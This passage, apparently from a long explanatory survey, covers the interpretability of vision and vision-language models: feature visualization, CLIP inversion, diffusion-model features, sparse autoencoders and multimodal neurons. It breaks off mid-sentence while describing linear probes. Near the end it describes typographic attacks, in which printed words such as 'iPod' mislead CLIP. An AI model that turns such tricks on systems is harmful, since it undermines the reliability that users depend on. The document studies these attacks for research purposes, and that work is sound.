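The most direct defense of these pictures is that people can learn something from them. In a 2021 experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people who looked at visualizations of a unit did better than chance at picking which of two photos excited it strongly. Geirhos and colleagues answer that their theorem allows the pictures to be informative about particular units, but that viewers currently can't know in advance which ones. The task was fairly easy, because one photo in each pair produced an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. People also did better when they saw dataset examples instead of computed pictures.

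It may eventually be possible to tell which units can be safely interpreted. In data from a similar experiment on 84 units, people found units easier to interpret when the gradient changed direction less in the first steps of the optimization (a correlation of −0.36 between the change in direction and the ease of interpretation). A different measure of how straight the optimization path was showed no relationship with ease of interpretation, so this is weak evidence at most.

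Defenders can also reply that they never meant anyone to use the pictures alone. The 2017 article warned that feature visualization by itself would never give a completely satisfactory understanding, and presented it as one tool among several. Critics of feature visualization recommend using it to explore rather than to confirm, together with dataset examples, although someone can tamper with those too. The two sides still disagree about whether a picture is evidence by itself of how a network handles ordinary images, and the critics seem right to me that it is not. A computed picture of a heart is a good reason to test the neuron on hearts, heart-shaped leaves and red circles, but the evidence that it responds to hearts would come from those tests.

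### Inverting CLIP and vision-language models

The same procedure works for models that have no fixed categories, if the target is a piece of text. This is called inversion. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, start from noise and adjust the image until CLIP's vector for it points in nearly the same direction as the vector for a prompt $p$. With $V$ for the image encoder, $T$ for the text encoder and $A$ for a small random change to the image, they look for

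$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\, \cos\big(V(A(x)),\, T(p)\big) - \alpha\, R_{TV}(x) - \beta \lVert x \rVert_1 \right]$$

The last term penalizes large pixel values. The resulting pictures can be surprisingly legible. A prompt for a panda as a mad scientist mixing chemicals produced a picture of that scene, even though CLIP was never trained to generate images. The prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced a big kitten chasing a small dog, which fits earlier evidence that CLIP treats a prompt more like a bag of words than a sentence.

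Inversion also brings out associations that the prompt doesn't mention. A second CLIP model classified 98 of the 100 pictures for "A successful student in university" as showing a man, and all 100 pictures for a nurse in a pediatric ward as showing a woman. The second model might share the first one's associations and apply them to ambiguous figures, so these numbers could overstate how clearly the pictures show men or women.

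Comparisons between models are more convincing, because the method stays the same. Kazemi and colleagues inverted the names of nine celebrities and ran the pictures through an automatic filter for not-safe-for-work images. For eight of the names, the filter flagged fewer pictures from a CLIP model trained on the public dataset LAION-2B than from OpenAI's original CLIP, which has the same type of image encoder. For one actress, it flagged 94 of 100 pictures from OpenAI's model and 43 of 100 from the LAION-2B model. This difference has to come from the models, most likely from their training data.

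One of their results is a reason for caution about the method. Pictures computed for "A beautiful landscape" also set off the filter, in three separate attempts. The words whose vectors were closest to the prompt's were harmless, such as "scenic" and "mountains", but those closest to the computed picture's vector included many obscenities. Optimization had evidently found a picture that matched the prompt well enough to meet the objective but also matched very different words. The researchers see this as a sign of poorly filtered training data, which is plausible, but they caution that CLIP's behavior under inversion may not show up in normal use.

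Researchers can compute a picture that makes a vision-language model more likely to give a chosen answer. In *MIMIC*, Jain and Stergiou (2025) give the model an image of noise and a question, such as whether the image shows a tiger or a dog, then adjust the pixels to make "tiger" more likely. Optimizing for the answer alone gave poor pictures. Those from a model built on LLaMA3-8B had an FID of 422. FID is a standard measure of how far a set of images is from real photos, and lower is better.

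The score improved to 317 when Jain and Stergiou added a term that makes the average and spread of the image encoder's activations match those for real images of the target. Several regularizers lowered it further, to 178. But the matching term makes it harder to say where the contents of a picture come from. Pictures for "rugby ball" contained jerseys and shorts, and pictures for "barn" contained prairies, which Jain and Stergiou interpret as correlations the model has learned. Real photos of rugby balls presumably contain plenty of jerseys too, so the matching term could have introduced the jerseys whether or not they make the model more likely to answer "rugby ball". Matching the statistics of photos of rugby balls on a plain background instead would help to settle this.

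### Features of a diffusion model

Diffusion models add two difficulties. They remove noise over many time-steps, so the same feature may do different things early and late. Many also work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) adapted feature visualization to handle both, and compared the raw channels of one layer in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with features learned by a sparse autoencoder.

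To find out when a feature is active, they first record the 20 most active features at each time-step across the model's training images. They then pick up to three time-steps at which the chosen feature appears among these 20 most often, and make a separate visualization for each.

They then optimize the latent $z$ instead of the pixels. This is about ten times faster in their setup, because the gradient doesn't have to pass through the decoder, and it avoids the checkerboard patterns that the decoder would add. Most values in a normal latent lie between −3 and 3, and values outside that range decode to garish colors, so they penalize them:

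$$R_{\text{range}}(z) = \text{mean}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(|z| - 3)^2\big)$$

A clean latent would still be the wrong input for an intermediate time-step, since the model learned to handle a particular amount of noise there. Before each pass through the model, they therefore mix in fresh random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_{\text{noise}} = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, z + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\; \epsilon$$

The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ comes from the model's noise schedule, and is close to 1 when there should be little noise and close to 0 when there should be a lot. The reasoning is sound, but noise made some visualizations clearer and others worse, so the researchers tried each feature with and without noise and reported the better result.

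The last change is to the starting image. They run the diffusion model while steering the target feature $i$, and scale the push along its direction to the feature's highest activation at each time-step:

$$\lambda_{i,t} = \gamma \cdot \max_{x} f_{i,t}(x)$$

Here $f_{i,t}(x)$ is the feature's activation on image $x$ at time-step $t$, and the maximum is taken over the images used to train the autoencoder. The strength $\gamma$ is 500 for these features and 50 for raw channels. Optimization starts from the resulting image and runs for 100 steps, which take about a minute.

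The main example is feature 9984. Its visualizations showed colorful strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, at every chosen time-step and from different random starts. The dataset examples shared no object or texture, but their compositions followed the same diagonal. The feature's activation reached 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal operation. Feature 10331 produced human figures at two of its three time-steps, and other features produced roses, cables and the foam of a waterfall. Raw channels were harder to interpret. The visualization of one channel mixed eyes, noses, paws and feathers, and its dataset examples were animals of several species.

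The high activation shows that the optimization worked, but it doesn't show that the diagonal reading is right. The raw channel with the animal parts reached 14.3, compared with a normal 3 to 5, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski conclude that the optimization had found an artificial maximum in that case. Activations far beyond the normal range also made the sabotage of the ResNet-50 possible.

A bigger concern is that the pictures depend on the steered starting image. When the researchers started from random noise instead, every channel and feature they tried gave only noise. Some of what a viewer sees may therefore be left over from the starting image. This clearly happened with feature 10331 at its third time-step, where the activation reached only 1.8 and the result was a plain image that resembled the start. For feature 9984, the paper's main text describes the steered images as a gray-beige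 pattern of strokes, while its appendix describes them as having no consistent diagonal structure. If the appendix is right, the optimization must have added the diagonal.

Even so, the diagonal may not be specific to this feature. During calibration, feature 15 produced diagonal green strokes and feature 14 diagonal cables. The layer could have several diagonal features, or the procedure could favor diagonals.

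The calibration relied heavily on judgment. The researchers tuned their settings by eye on the first 30 raw channels and the first 30 autoencoder features. After the first stage, they continued with only the six of each whose starting images looked most promising. The choice of regularizer could change what a feature appeared to show. Feature 14 looked like a muddy crowd under weak regularization and like cables under stronger regularization. The researchers preferred the cables partly because they matched the dataset examples, so that match is not independent evidence that the feature represents cables. They also used different regularizers for the raw channels and the autoencoder features, which makes it harder to credit the autoencoder alone for the clearer pictures.

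The best evidence about feature 9984 is probably the dataset examples, because they don't depend on the steered image the optimization started from. But people who have just seen a picture full of diagonal strokes may find diagonals in many images. One test would be to mirror the dataset examples from left to right and measure the feature's activation again. Mirroring reverses the diagonals but keeps the objects and colors, so the activation should drop sharply if the feature responds to the diagonals' direction. A second test would be to start the optimization from an image made by steering a different feature and see whether the strokes still appear.

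## Features extracted by sparse autoencoders, and how far to trust them

The label "cat" doesn't fit the neuron whose computed pictures showed cats, foxes and cars. If most neurons are like this one, a search for a heart neuron may find nothing, even in a network that handles hearts well. Researchers now usually get around this problem with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are used to find directions in a layer's activation space instead of single neurons. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one property.

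### More features than neurons

If each property of an image had its own neuron, a layer with 2,304 neurons could represent at most 2,304 properties. The superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022, is that networks represent many more by giving each property a direction instead. An activation vector $h$ with $n$ coordinates is then a sum

$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j, \qquad m \gg n$$

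where $f_j$ is the direction for property $j$ and $a_j$ is how strongly that property is present. For any one image, most of the $a_j$ are zero. More than $n$ directions can't all be at right angles to each other, but in a space with many dimensions a huge number can come close. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so they barely interfere. The price is that each neuron takes part in many directions and therefore responds to many unrelated things.

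The smallest example has two neurons and three symbols, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$v_{\text{heart}} = (1, 0) \qquad v_{\text{star}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right) \qquad v_{\text{arrow}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The left neuron's activation is 1 for a heart and −0.5 for a star or an arrow. The right neuron's is 0 for a heart, 0.87 for a star and −0.87 for an arrow. Neither neuron stands for one symbol. But someone who knows the three directions can take the dot product of the activation vector with each of them and replace negative results with zero, which is the ReLU function again:

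| Symbols in the image | Activation vector | Heart | Star | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Heart and star | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Heart, star and arrow | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This recovers a lone heart exactly. When a star joins it, the heart contributes 1 to its own dot product and the star contributes −0.5, so both symbols are recovered at half strength. Doubling every result would correct this, but a lone heart would then give 2. No weighted sum followed by a ReLU gives 1 for a heart alone, with a star and with an arrow while giving 0 whenever there is no heart. When all three symbols are present, their vectors cancel, and the result is the same as for an empty image. No method of reading the activations could distinguish these two cases, so superposition only works if few features are present at once.

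### Encoder, decoder and loss

In a real network, nobody knows the directions in advance. An SAE learns them from a large collection of activation vectors. Its encoder turns each vector into a longer list of feature activations $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\quad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $z_j$ is the amount of that direction in the reconstruction. The list is usually many times longer than the original vector, for instance 73,728 features for a layer of 2,304 neurons. Training makes the following loss as small as possible on average:

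$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The squared distance penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the sum penalizes strong or numerous activations. Without the sum, an SAE with more features than neurons could copy its input. The penalty also shrinks the activations. For the lone heart, if the SAE has learned the right direction, the loss is $(1 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$ instead of 1. A variant called TopK drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero.

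The loss doesn't reward directions for being used by the network or recognizable to a person. SAE users assume that a sparse and accurate reconstruction will consist of such directions, but the loss alone can't confirm this.

### An eye, a collar and a frown

Vivid examples of features for drawn things come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied drawings written as text, either as ASCII art or as SVG, a format that describes a picture as a list of shapes with coordinates and colors. The models received only this text, not pixels.

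The team had Claude draw smiley faces in ASCII and SVG, removed every comment that might reveal the subject, and examined SAE features in a middle layer of Claude Haiku 3.5. One feature was active on the eyes of the ASCII face, on the SVG code for the circles that formed the eyes, and on prose about eyes in several languages.

An @ sign activated this feature only after the top of a head, which could be as little as an underscore and a line with slashes for the forehead. In SVG, a circle for the face was enough. When the researchers moved the eyes to the top of the file, the activation disappeared, although the code for the whole face followed. A language model processes text in order, so when it reached the eyes it had no information that a face was coming.

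When researchers gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a dog drawn in code, some features responded to the wrong parts. The eye feature was also active on the ears and nose. A "mouth and lips" feature normally responded most to the curve that formed the mouth. But when the researchers moved the code for the mouth and tail away from the code for the eyes, the feature responded most to the dog's collar, a rounded red rectangle, and stayed active on the bell. They don't know whether this was because of the collar's shape, its closeness to the eyes in the code, or its closeness to them in the picture. Changing the collar's coordinates without moving its line of code would separate the last two explanations.

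These features seem to track a running guess about what each new shape is. The ASCII benchmarks left open whether a model that names a text drawing uses the arrangement of its characters or just a few distinctive fragments. Here, the effect of the same @ depended on what came before it, and the number of characters in each line also mattered. This is better evidence that a model uses arrangement than a benchmark score is, though a model could also have learned which characters tend to follow which in typed faces.

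The team also steered what Sonnet 4.5 drew. They gave it the SVG code of a smiley and asked for a similar drawing. Steering against a "say smile" feature, which is active where the model is likely to write "smile" next, turned the smile into a frown. At about half that strength, the mouth was straight. In the original code, the mouth is a curve between two points at y = 60, pulled toward a control point at y = 80. In SVG, y increases downward, so the curve dips in the middle, making a smile. Changing the 80 to 60 would flatten the mouth, and changing it to 40 would make a frown, so a gradual change in one number could produce the whole transition.

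Steering toward the "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and steering toward "say wrinkles" added wrinkles. Features like these, which are tied to the model's next word, worked better for steering than features that respond to a concept in the input, so the best feature for detecting a smile may not be the best one for drawing it.

Tarng and colleagues ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments described at a lab meeting. They present chosen examples rather than success rates, and they don't compare the steered drawings with drawings made by steering equally strongly in random directions. The frown is still hard to dismiss as damage to the model, because the rest of the face stayed intact. But the experiments used language models that process code, and an image encoder might represent a drawn eye quite differently.

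### Partly random autoencoders

An SAE with tens of thousands of features will contain some that look meaningful by chance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters, first with artificial activations whose true features they knew. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation vector combined about 20 of them. They trained four types of SAE on these vectors, giving each SAE the correct number of features.

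In the more realistic version, some true features were common and most were rare. The reconstructions from all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of the types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three types still recovered almost none.

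An SAE can reconstruct activations well even when most of the directions it uses are wrong. It can also miss features for rare symbols, so a network may have a feature for an obscure road sign even if the SAE has none.

For real activations, the researchers froze parts of the SAE at random values, trained the rest, and compared the result with a fully trained SAE. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on interpretability, measured as how accurately a language model can use a feature's written label to predict which texts activate it. The partly random one scored 0.87 (0.88 in the paper's results section). When a single feature had to predict a concept such as sentiment, the fully trained SAE scored 0.72 and the partly random one 0.69. On a test of editing one fact about a city without changing others, they scored 0.72 and 0.73 respectively.

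The baseline that came closest on interpretability was only partly random. Its directions could move during training as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, such a direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature, about 30 times the typical value for two random directions. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a true feature has practically no chance of falling inside the permitted regions, but this doesn't rule out partial alignment.

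Stricter versions of the baselines did somewhat worse. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95 lowered the fact-editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. With a completely random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on interpretability. Across 30 comparisons for each measure, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 for single-feature prediction and in 20 for fact editing. The word "match" in the paper's summary therefore slightly overstates the baselines' performance, but a high score on these tests is still weak evidence that training found the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against SAEs.

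All these scores, including the 0.87, come from two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, so they are not results about vision. The paper's only evidence on image models is a comparison by eye of trained SAEs and SAEs with random weights, in four layers of a CLIP model. Some trained features in two of the layers showed clearer concepts, while many in the other two were ambiguous.

### Autoencoders trained on image encoders

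There is a more favorable comparison for vision in Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. They used the fact that ImageNet's 1,000 categories belong to a tree of concepts, in which several species of whale sit under "whale". For each feature, they listed the set $C$ of categories that activate it and found the smallest branch of the tree that contains them all. If that branch has $N$ categories, the feature's coverage is

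$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C|}{N}$$

A feature that is active on every kind of whale and on nothing else has a coverage of 1. In DINOv2, 479 SAE features had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of an equal number of random vectors and none of the encoder's original units. One late layer had 90 features that each completely covered a group of categories, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships.

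The gap between 479 and 6 is much larger than any in the language-model comparison, but it is also easier to achieve because these random vectors had no training. A random vector may well be active on a large mixture of categories, which almost rules out high coverage, so some of the advantage could come from sparsity alone. Running the same test on partly frozen SAEs would show how much. The 479 features are only about 0.1% of the 491,520 in the comparison, although many of the others may represent things that the tree doesn't include, such as most symbols.

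Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic result in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They trained three types of SAE on three image encoders and three photo collections, 27 combinations in all, and scored each on seven measures. Reconstruction was good almost everywhere. Scores on the interpretability measures were mostly poor and didn't agree with one another. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations ran in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts. They conclude that no single measure is enough.

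That conclusion is plausible, but some of the SAEs themselves look unsuccessful. In the basic type, about half of all features were active at a time, which is hardly sparse. Its score for overlap between feature directions was also identical to four decimal places for all three photo collections, which would be a strange coincidence unless the directions had barely moved from a shared random start. Even so, written labels predicted feature activations better for the basic SAEs than for the TopK SAEs in all nine combinations of encoder and collection. If the basic SAEs' directions were close to random, this would be another case of a nearly random dictionary doing well on a standard test.

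### What people can tell from a feature

A more direct approach is to test what people understand when they look at a feature. In the experiments on feature visualization, people chose which of two photos activated a unit more strongly. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this kind of task by replacing the strongly activating examples with ones from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the unit. People still chose correctly in 60% of trials for a ResNet-50 and 54% for a vision transformer, where chance is 50%. The weakly activating examples presumably let them rule out one of the photos. Better-than-chance results on such tasks therefore overstate how well people understand a unit.

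Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong option. Participants saw a computer-generated picture of an SAE feature, nine photos that activated it strongly, and heatmaps showing where in each photo it was active. Some then clicked on the place in a new photo where they expected the feature to be active. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people about features from six vision transformers.

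To score a click, let $p$ be the share of pixels that are no hotter on the heatmap than the one clicked, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for a pixel of average heat. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{2} + \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{2(1 - p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5, and a click on the hottest pixel scores 1. The paper calls 0.5 the chance level, but a click on a random pixel scores $0.75 - p_\mu/2$ on average. For a feature confined to a small spot, with $p_\mu = 0.8$, the average is 0.35.

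In the table, click scores are on a scale of 0 to 100, and agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of a feature were. The last column gives the share of features that have a similar direction in a second SAE trained from a different random start.

| Model | Click score | Agreement | Confidence | Found again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 80.4% |
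| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 64.6% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 50.1% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 50.7% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 76.6% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 83.7% |

The models trained on category labels had the most understandable features, and the four general-purpose models did worse than ViT-B, the label-trained model of the same size. Colin and colleagues found no link between how understandable a model's features were and how well it performed on vision tasks. The best predictor of understandability was how concentrated a feature's activity was within the image, which had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the click scores. The scoring rule can't explain this correlation, since it gives random clicks lower scores for concentrated features.

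But six models is a small sample, and they differ in many ways. The researchers also chose features by their importance for classifying ImageNet photos, which may favor models trained on labels.

People were most confident about DINOv2, whose features had the lowest click scores and the least agreement. So if a researcher looks at nine photos and feels sure that a feature means "heart", that feeling is weak evidence that it does.

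### Training the same autoencoder twice

If a feature belongs to the network, an SAE retrained from a different random start should find it again. Colin and colleagues counted a feature as recurring if a direction in the second SAE had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with it. By that fairly loose standard, between 50% and 84% of features recurred. DINOv2 had the highest share of recurring features but also the least understandable features, so a feature that recurs isn't necessarily easy to interpret.

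Two features can also point the same way but be active on different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what happens when one removes them. For each sampled feature, Li found the closest partner in another SAE trained on the same layer. Li then subtracted the feature's contribution from the activations, ran the rest of the encoder and recorded the change $\delta$ in its output. Doing the same with the partner gave a change $\delta'$. The pair passes if

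$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \le 0.25$$

where the sums run over the test images. In other words, the difference between the two changes can be at most half as large as the original change.

Only 12% of pairs passed in a middle layer of DINOv2, compared with 41% in a late layer of SigLIP and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 with an SAE half as wide. The SAEs in the middle layer were the least sparse, with 552 features active at a time versus 76 in the narrower SAE. That could explain part of the difference, but the settings also differ in other ways. Each SAE learned from only 4,000 images, and more data might have made the features more stable.

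Few of the failures seem to be harmless cases in which the second SAE has split a feature into several, though such splitting is common. Li allowed for it by replacing the partner with up to eight features, or with a weighted sum of all of them, and few additional pairs passed. With the narrow SAE, for instance, the number passing rose from 1,790 to at most 1,852 out of 2,560.

Li's controls almost never passed. The share was 0% when the other SAE had random directions and when Li shuffled the partners. This sounds like exactly the contrast that the language-model scores failed to show, but the random control was close to certain to fail. Suppose $c$ is the cosine between two features' directions, $\rho$ the cosine between their activations across the image patches, and $r$ the ratio of their strengths. In the layer where Li removes the features, the error is then

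$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Even with the best possible $r$, this is at least $1 - c^2\rho^2$, so it can fall to 0.25 only if $c$ is at least about 0.87. A random direction in a space of hundreds of dimensions practically never comes that close. Similar directions aren't enough, because by the same formula two features with identical directions and equal strength still fail if $\rho$ is below 0.875.

In a more informative control, Li trained SAEs on random vectors with the same overall variances and correlations as the real activations, in the two late-layer settings. Only one of 5,120 pairs passed, so the matches between ordinary SAEs can't come from those statistics alone. A researcher can test a single heart feature by training the SAE a few more times and checking whether removing its counterpart in each new SAE has the same effect. A feature that fails may still be useful for exploring, but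 its exact boundaries probably depend on the particular training run.

### Labels written by a language model

Researchers often have a language model label features because there are hundreds of thousands of them, too many to inspect by hand. In the experiments on partly random SAEs, GPT-4o-mini received up to 15 of the texts that most strongly activated a feature and wrote a short description of the feature. Another copy of the model then received the description and 100 new texts, half of which activated the feature, and predicted which ones activated it. The interpretability scores of 0.90 and 0.87 are the average accuracies of these predictions.

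A label that is too broad can easily pass such a test. Suppose a vision feature responds only to red hearts and gets the label "red objects". If the test uses 50 pictures of red hearts and 50 random pictures, four of which contain something red, predictions based on the label are right for 96 of the 100. If the test uses red circles and red cars instead of the random pictures, they are right for only 50. The feature's strongest examples can't rule out this mistake, and the same is true of dataset examples for a neuron.

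A test can also miss the opposite mistake, in which a feature is inactive even though the thing its label describes is present. Tang, Lagzian and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders*, used multimodal models to describe 5,309 visual patterns, and human annotators agreed with the descriptions in 93% of cases. But the annotators judged only images that had activated the feature, so a feature labeled "human figures" could be active on one picture of a person in a hundred and still get full agreement. The researchers had also already discarded patterns with an accuracy of 80% or less, and some of the remaining labels are very general, such as "Visual art and creative representations". Missed detections affect the paper's own use of the patterns to count physical errors in generated pictures, because an undetected error makes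 a generator look better.

Chiaburu and colleagues include images on which a feature may be inactive when they test its label. They cut each photo into a 4 by 4 grid and have a captioning model describe each square. A language model then writes a label for the feature, using the captions and activations from five photos that activate it strongly. It uses the label to predict the activation in every square of five more such photos and five random ones, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Shuffling the captions reduced the score from 0.35 to about zero, which shows that the score depended on the captions.

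People also did the task for two features, one for branches and one for water. Their scores on each image had a correlation of 0.62 with the language model's, but with 14 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The grid is a particular problem for symbols. If a heart spans four squares, the language model may receive four captions about curved red shapes, which would give it no good reason to write "heart". A low score could therefore result from the captions instead of the feature.

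To validate the label "heart" for a feature, researchers would need pictures that distinguish it from other plausible labels. Black hearts, outlined hearts and hearts made with two hands should activate the feature, while red circles, spades and roses should not. Researchers should test weak activations as well as strong ones, and report both false alarms and misses. The label should also predict the activations better than "red object" or "Valentine's card" does. If the network uses the feature to recognize hearts, removing the feature should harm its recognition of hearts much more than its recognition of spades.

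## How a model links a picture with the written word for it

The written word "heart" looks nothing like a picture of a heart, so a network that responds to both must have learned the connection during training. CLIP models can learn it from captions.

### Why matching captions rewards reading

CLIP trains on batches of $N$ images with their captions. If $v_i$ is the vector for image $i$ and $t_j$ the vector for caption $j$, both of length 1, the loss for image $i$ is

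$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(v_i \cdot t_j/\tau)}$$

The loss is small when the image's vector is closer to its own caption's vector than to the other captions' vectors. $\tau$ sets how much a small difference in similarity affects the loss. A corresponding term compares each caption with all the images.

Suppose a batch contains photos of two nearly identical bakeries, with the captions "Rosa's Bakery" and "Miller's Bakery". If the image encoder represents only the building, both captions might have a similarity of 0.30 with the first photo, which gives a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the encoder also represents the name on the shop sign, the similarity with the right caption might rise to 0.35. With $\tau = 0.01$, the loss drops to about 0.007. The loss doesn't distinguish between recognizing a thing and reading its name, so training reinforces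 whichever lowers the loss.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) argues more generally that a network that processes captions tends to learn abstract topics, so either it has to give up those topics or the image encoder has to develop visual counterparts. The paper also reports similar features in an early version of CLIP that learned by predicting text instead of matching it to images. This suggests the captions matter more than the exact form of the loss.

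CLIP's ability to link written words with their meanings depended on the script. One neuron responded to pictures of the words "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", although OpenAI had filtered the training data for English. But the researchers found no word in a non-Latin script that the model connected with its meaning. Arabic or Chinese writing instead activated neurons for the corresponding part of the world.

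### Neurons for spiders and money

Goh and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer of a mid-sized CLIP model using feature visualization, dataset examples, and pictures of English words. Neuron 244 responded to photos of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comic drawings and spider icons, and to the written word "spider". By comparison, a face neuron in the older classifier Inception-V1 responded to photographed faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

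Other neurons responded to conventional signs. One responded to crosses, crowns of thorns and the written name of Jesus. Another responded to the Pride flag, rainbows and the word "LGBT". The researchers sampled 50 neurons from the layer and judged 76% interpretable and another 18% polysemantic but with interpretable parts.

OpenAI also described a finance neuron that responded to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Its researchers could get the model to classify a picture of a dog as a piggy bank by adding text that activated this neuron.

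"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" reports no neuron for San Francisco, although CLIP could often recognize that the researchers' own photos were taken in the city, and sometimes in which neighborhood. The information didn't seem to break down into neurons for "California" and "city" either. The researchers suspected that it was stored as a direction in activation space or in some more complicated form.

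### A concept or a bundle of associations

The model had a neuron for Donald Trump. Goh and colleagues labeled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Over 90% of the images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated it more weakly, and photos of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags pushed it below zero. The neuron's response to a person roughly matched how closely people associate that person with Trump, which makes it hard to say what such a neuron represents.

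Flags and country names activated an East Africa neuron most strongly, but its medium activations, which were much more common, mostly had to do with ethnicity. Someone who saw only the top examples would call it a neuron for countries and miss most of what it responds to.

The model also associated written words by spelling. To compare words, the researchers gave the image encoder a picture of each word and subtracted its average response to 10,000 English words. Without that step, the encoder's responses to even unrelated words are nearly identical, because every picture shows black text on white. The nearest neighbors of "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Les". Those of "Xbox" included "Nintendo", but also "Lightbox". One neuron responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

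Goh and colleagues avoid the term "concept neuron", which they think invites overinterpretation, and compare these neurons to topics in a language model. The comparison to topics fits the evidence better than "concept neuron" does. By convention, "$$$" stands for money, not piggy banks. A neuron that responds to both "$$$" and piggy banks can help match an image with a caption about saving, but the rest of the network can't distinguish between the two from that neuron's activation alone.

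### The apple labeled "iPod"

The best-known demonstration of CLIP's reading uses a Granny Smith apple. CLIP classified the apple correctly until a paper label with the word "iPod" was attached, then classified it as "iPod" with near certainty. OpenAI called this a typographic attack. In another example, "iPod" was written eight times over a photo of a meerkat, and CLIP assigned 95.5% to "iPod" and 0.2% to "meerkat".

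Correct labels raise CLIP's accuracy. When the researcher Stanislav Fort added the right name to every picture in a standard test set, it rose from 87.37% to 100%. Misleading text also affects models other than early versions of CLIP. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a test of 99 vision-language models on the SCAM benchmark, in which such text lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

Critics of the apple example replied that CLIP had to choose one name from a fixed list, and that the picture really did contain both an apple and the word "iPod". In informal demonstrations, better-worded options greatly reduced the errors. The way CLIP computes its answers explains how this can happen. The probability of option $k$ is

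$$p_k = \frac{\exp(v \cdot t_k/\tau)}{\sum_m \exp(v \cdot t_m/\tau)}$$

Suppose the picture has a similarity of 0.27 with "an apple" and 0.30 with "an iPod". With $\tau = 0.01$, CLIP gives "an iPod" a probability of 95%, although the similarities differ by only 0.03. If someone adds the option "an apple with a label that says iPod" and its similarity is 0.34, that option gets 98%, even though the image vector $v$ hasn't changed.

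So CLIP may have detected the apple even when it answered "iPod". But choosing the longer option doesn't show that it detected which was the object and which was the label. The inversion experiments suggested that CLIP treats a prompt more like a bag of words than a sentence, so it might choose that option just because the wording includes both "apple" and "iPod". A fairer test would also offer "an iPod with a label that says apple".

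### Reading the word from each layer

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied the image encoders of five CLIP models. They took photos from 100 ImageNet categories and printed the name of a wrong category on each, so every image had one label for the object and another for the word. They trained a separate linear probe for each label at every layer of each encoder, using only the CLS token, the vector for the whole image.

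With 100 possible labels, a probe learns a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each one. For the CLS activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, its answer is

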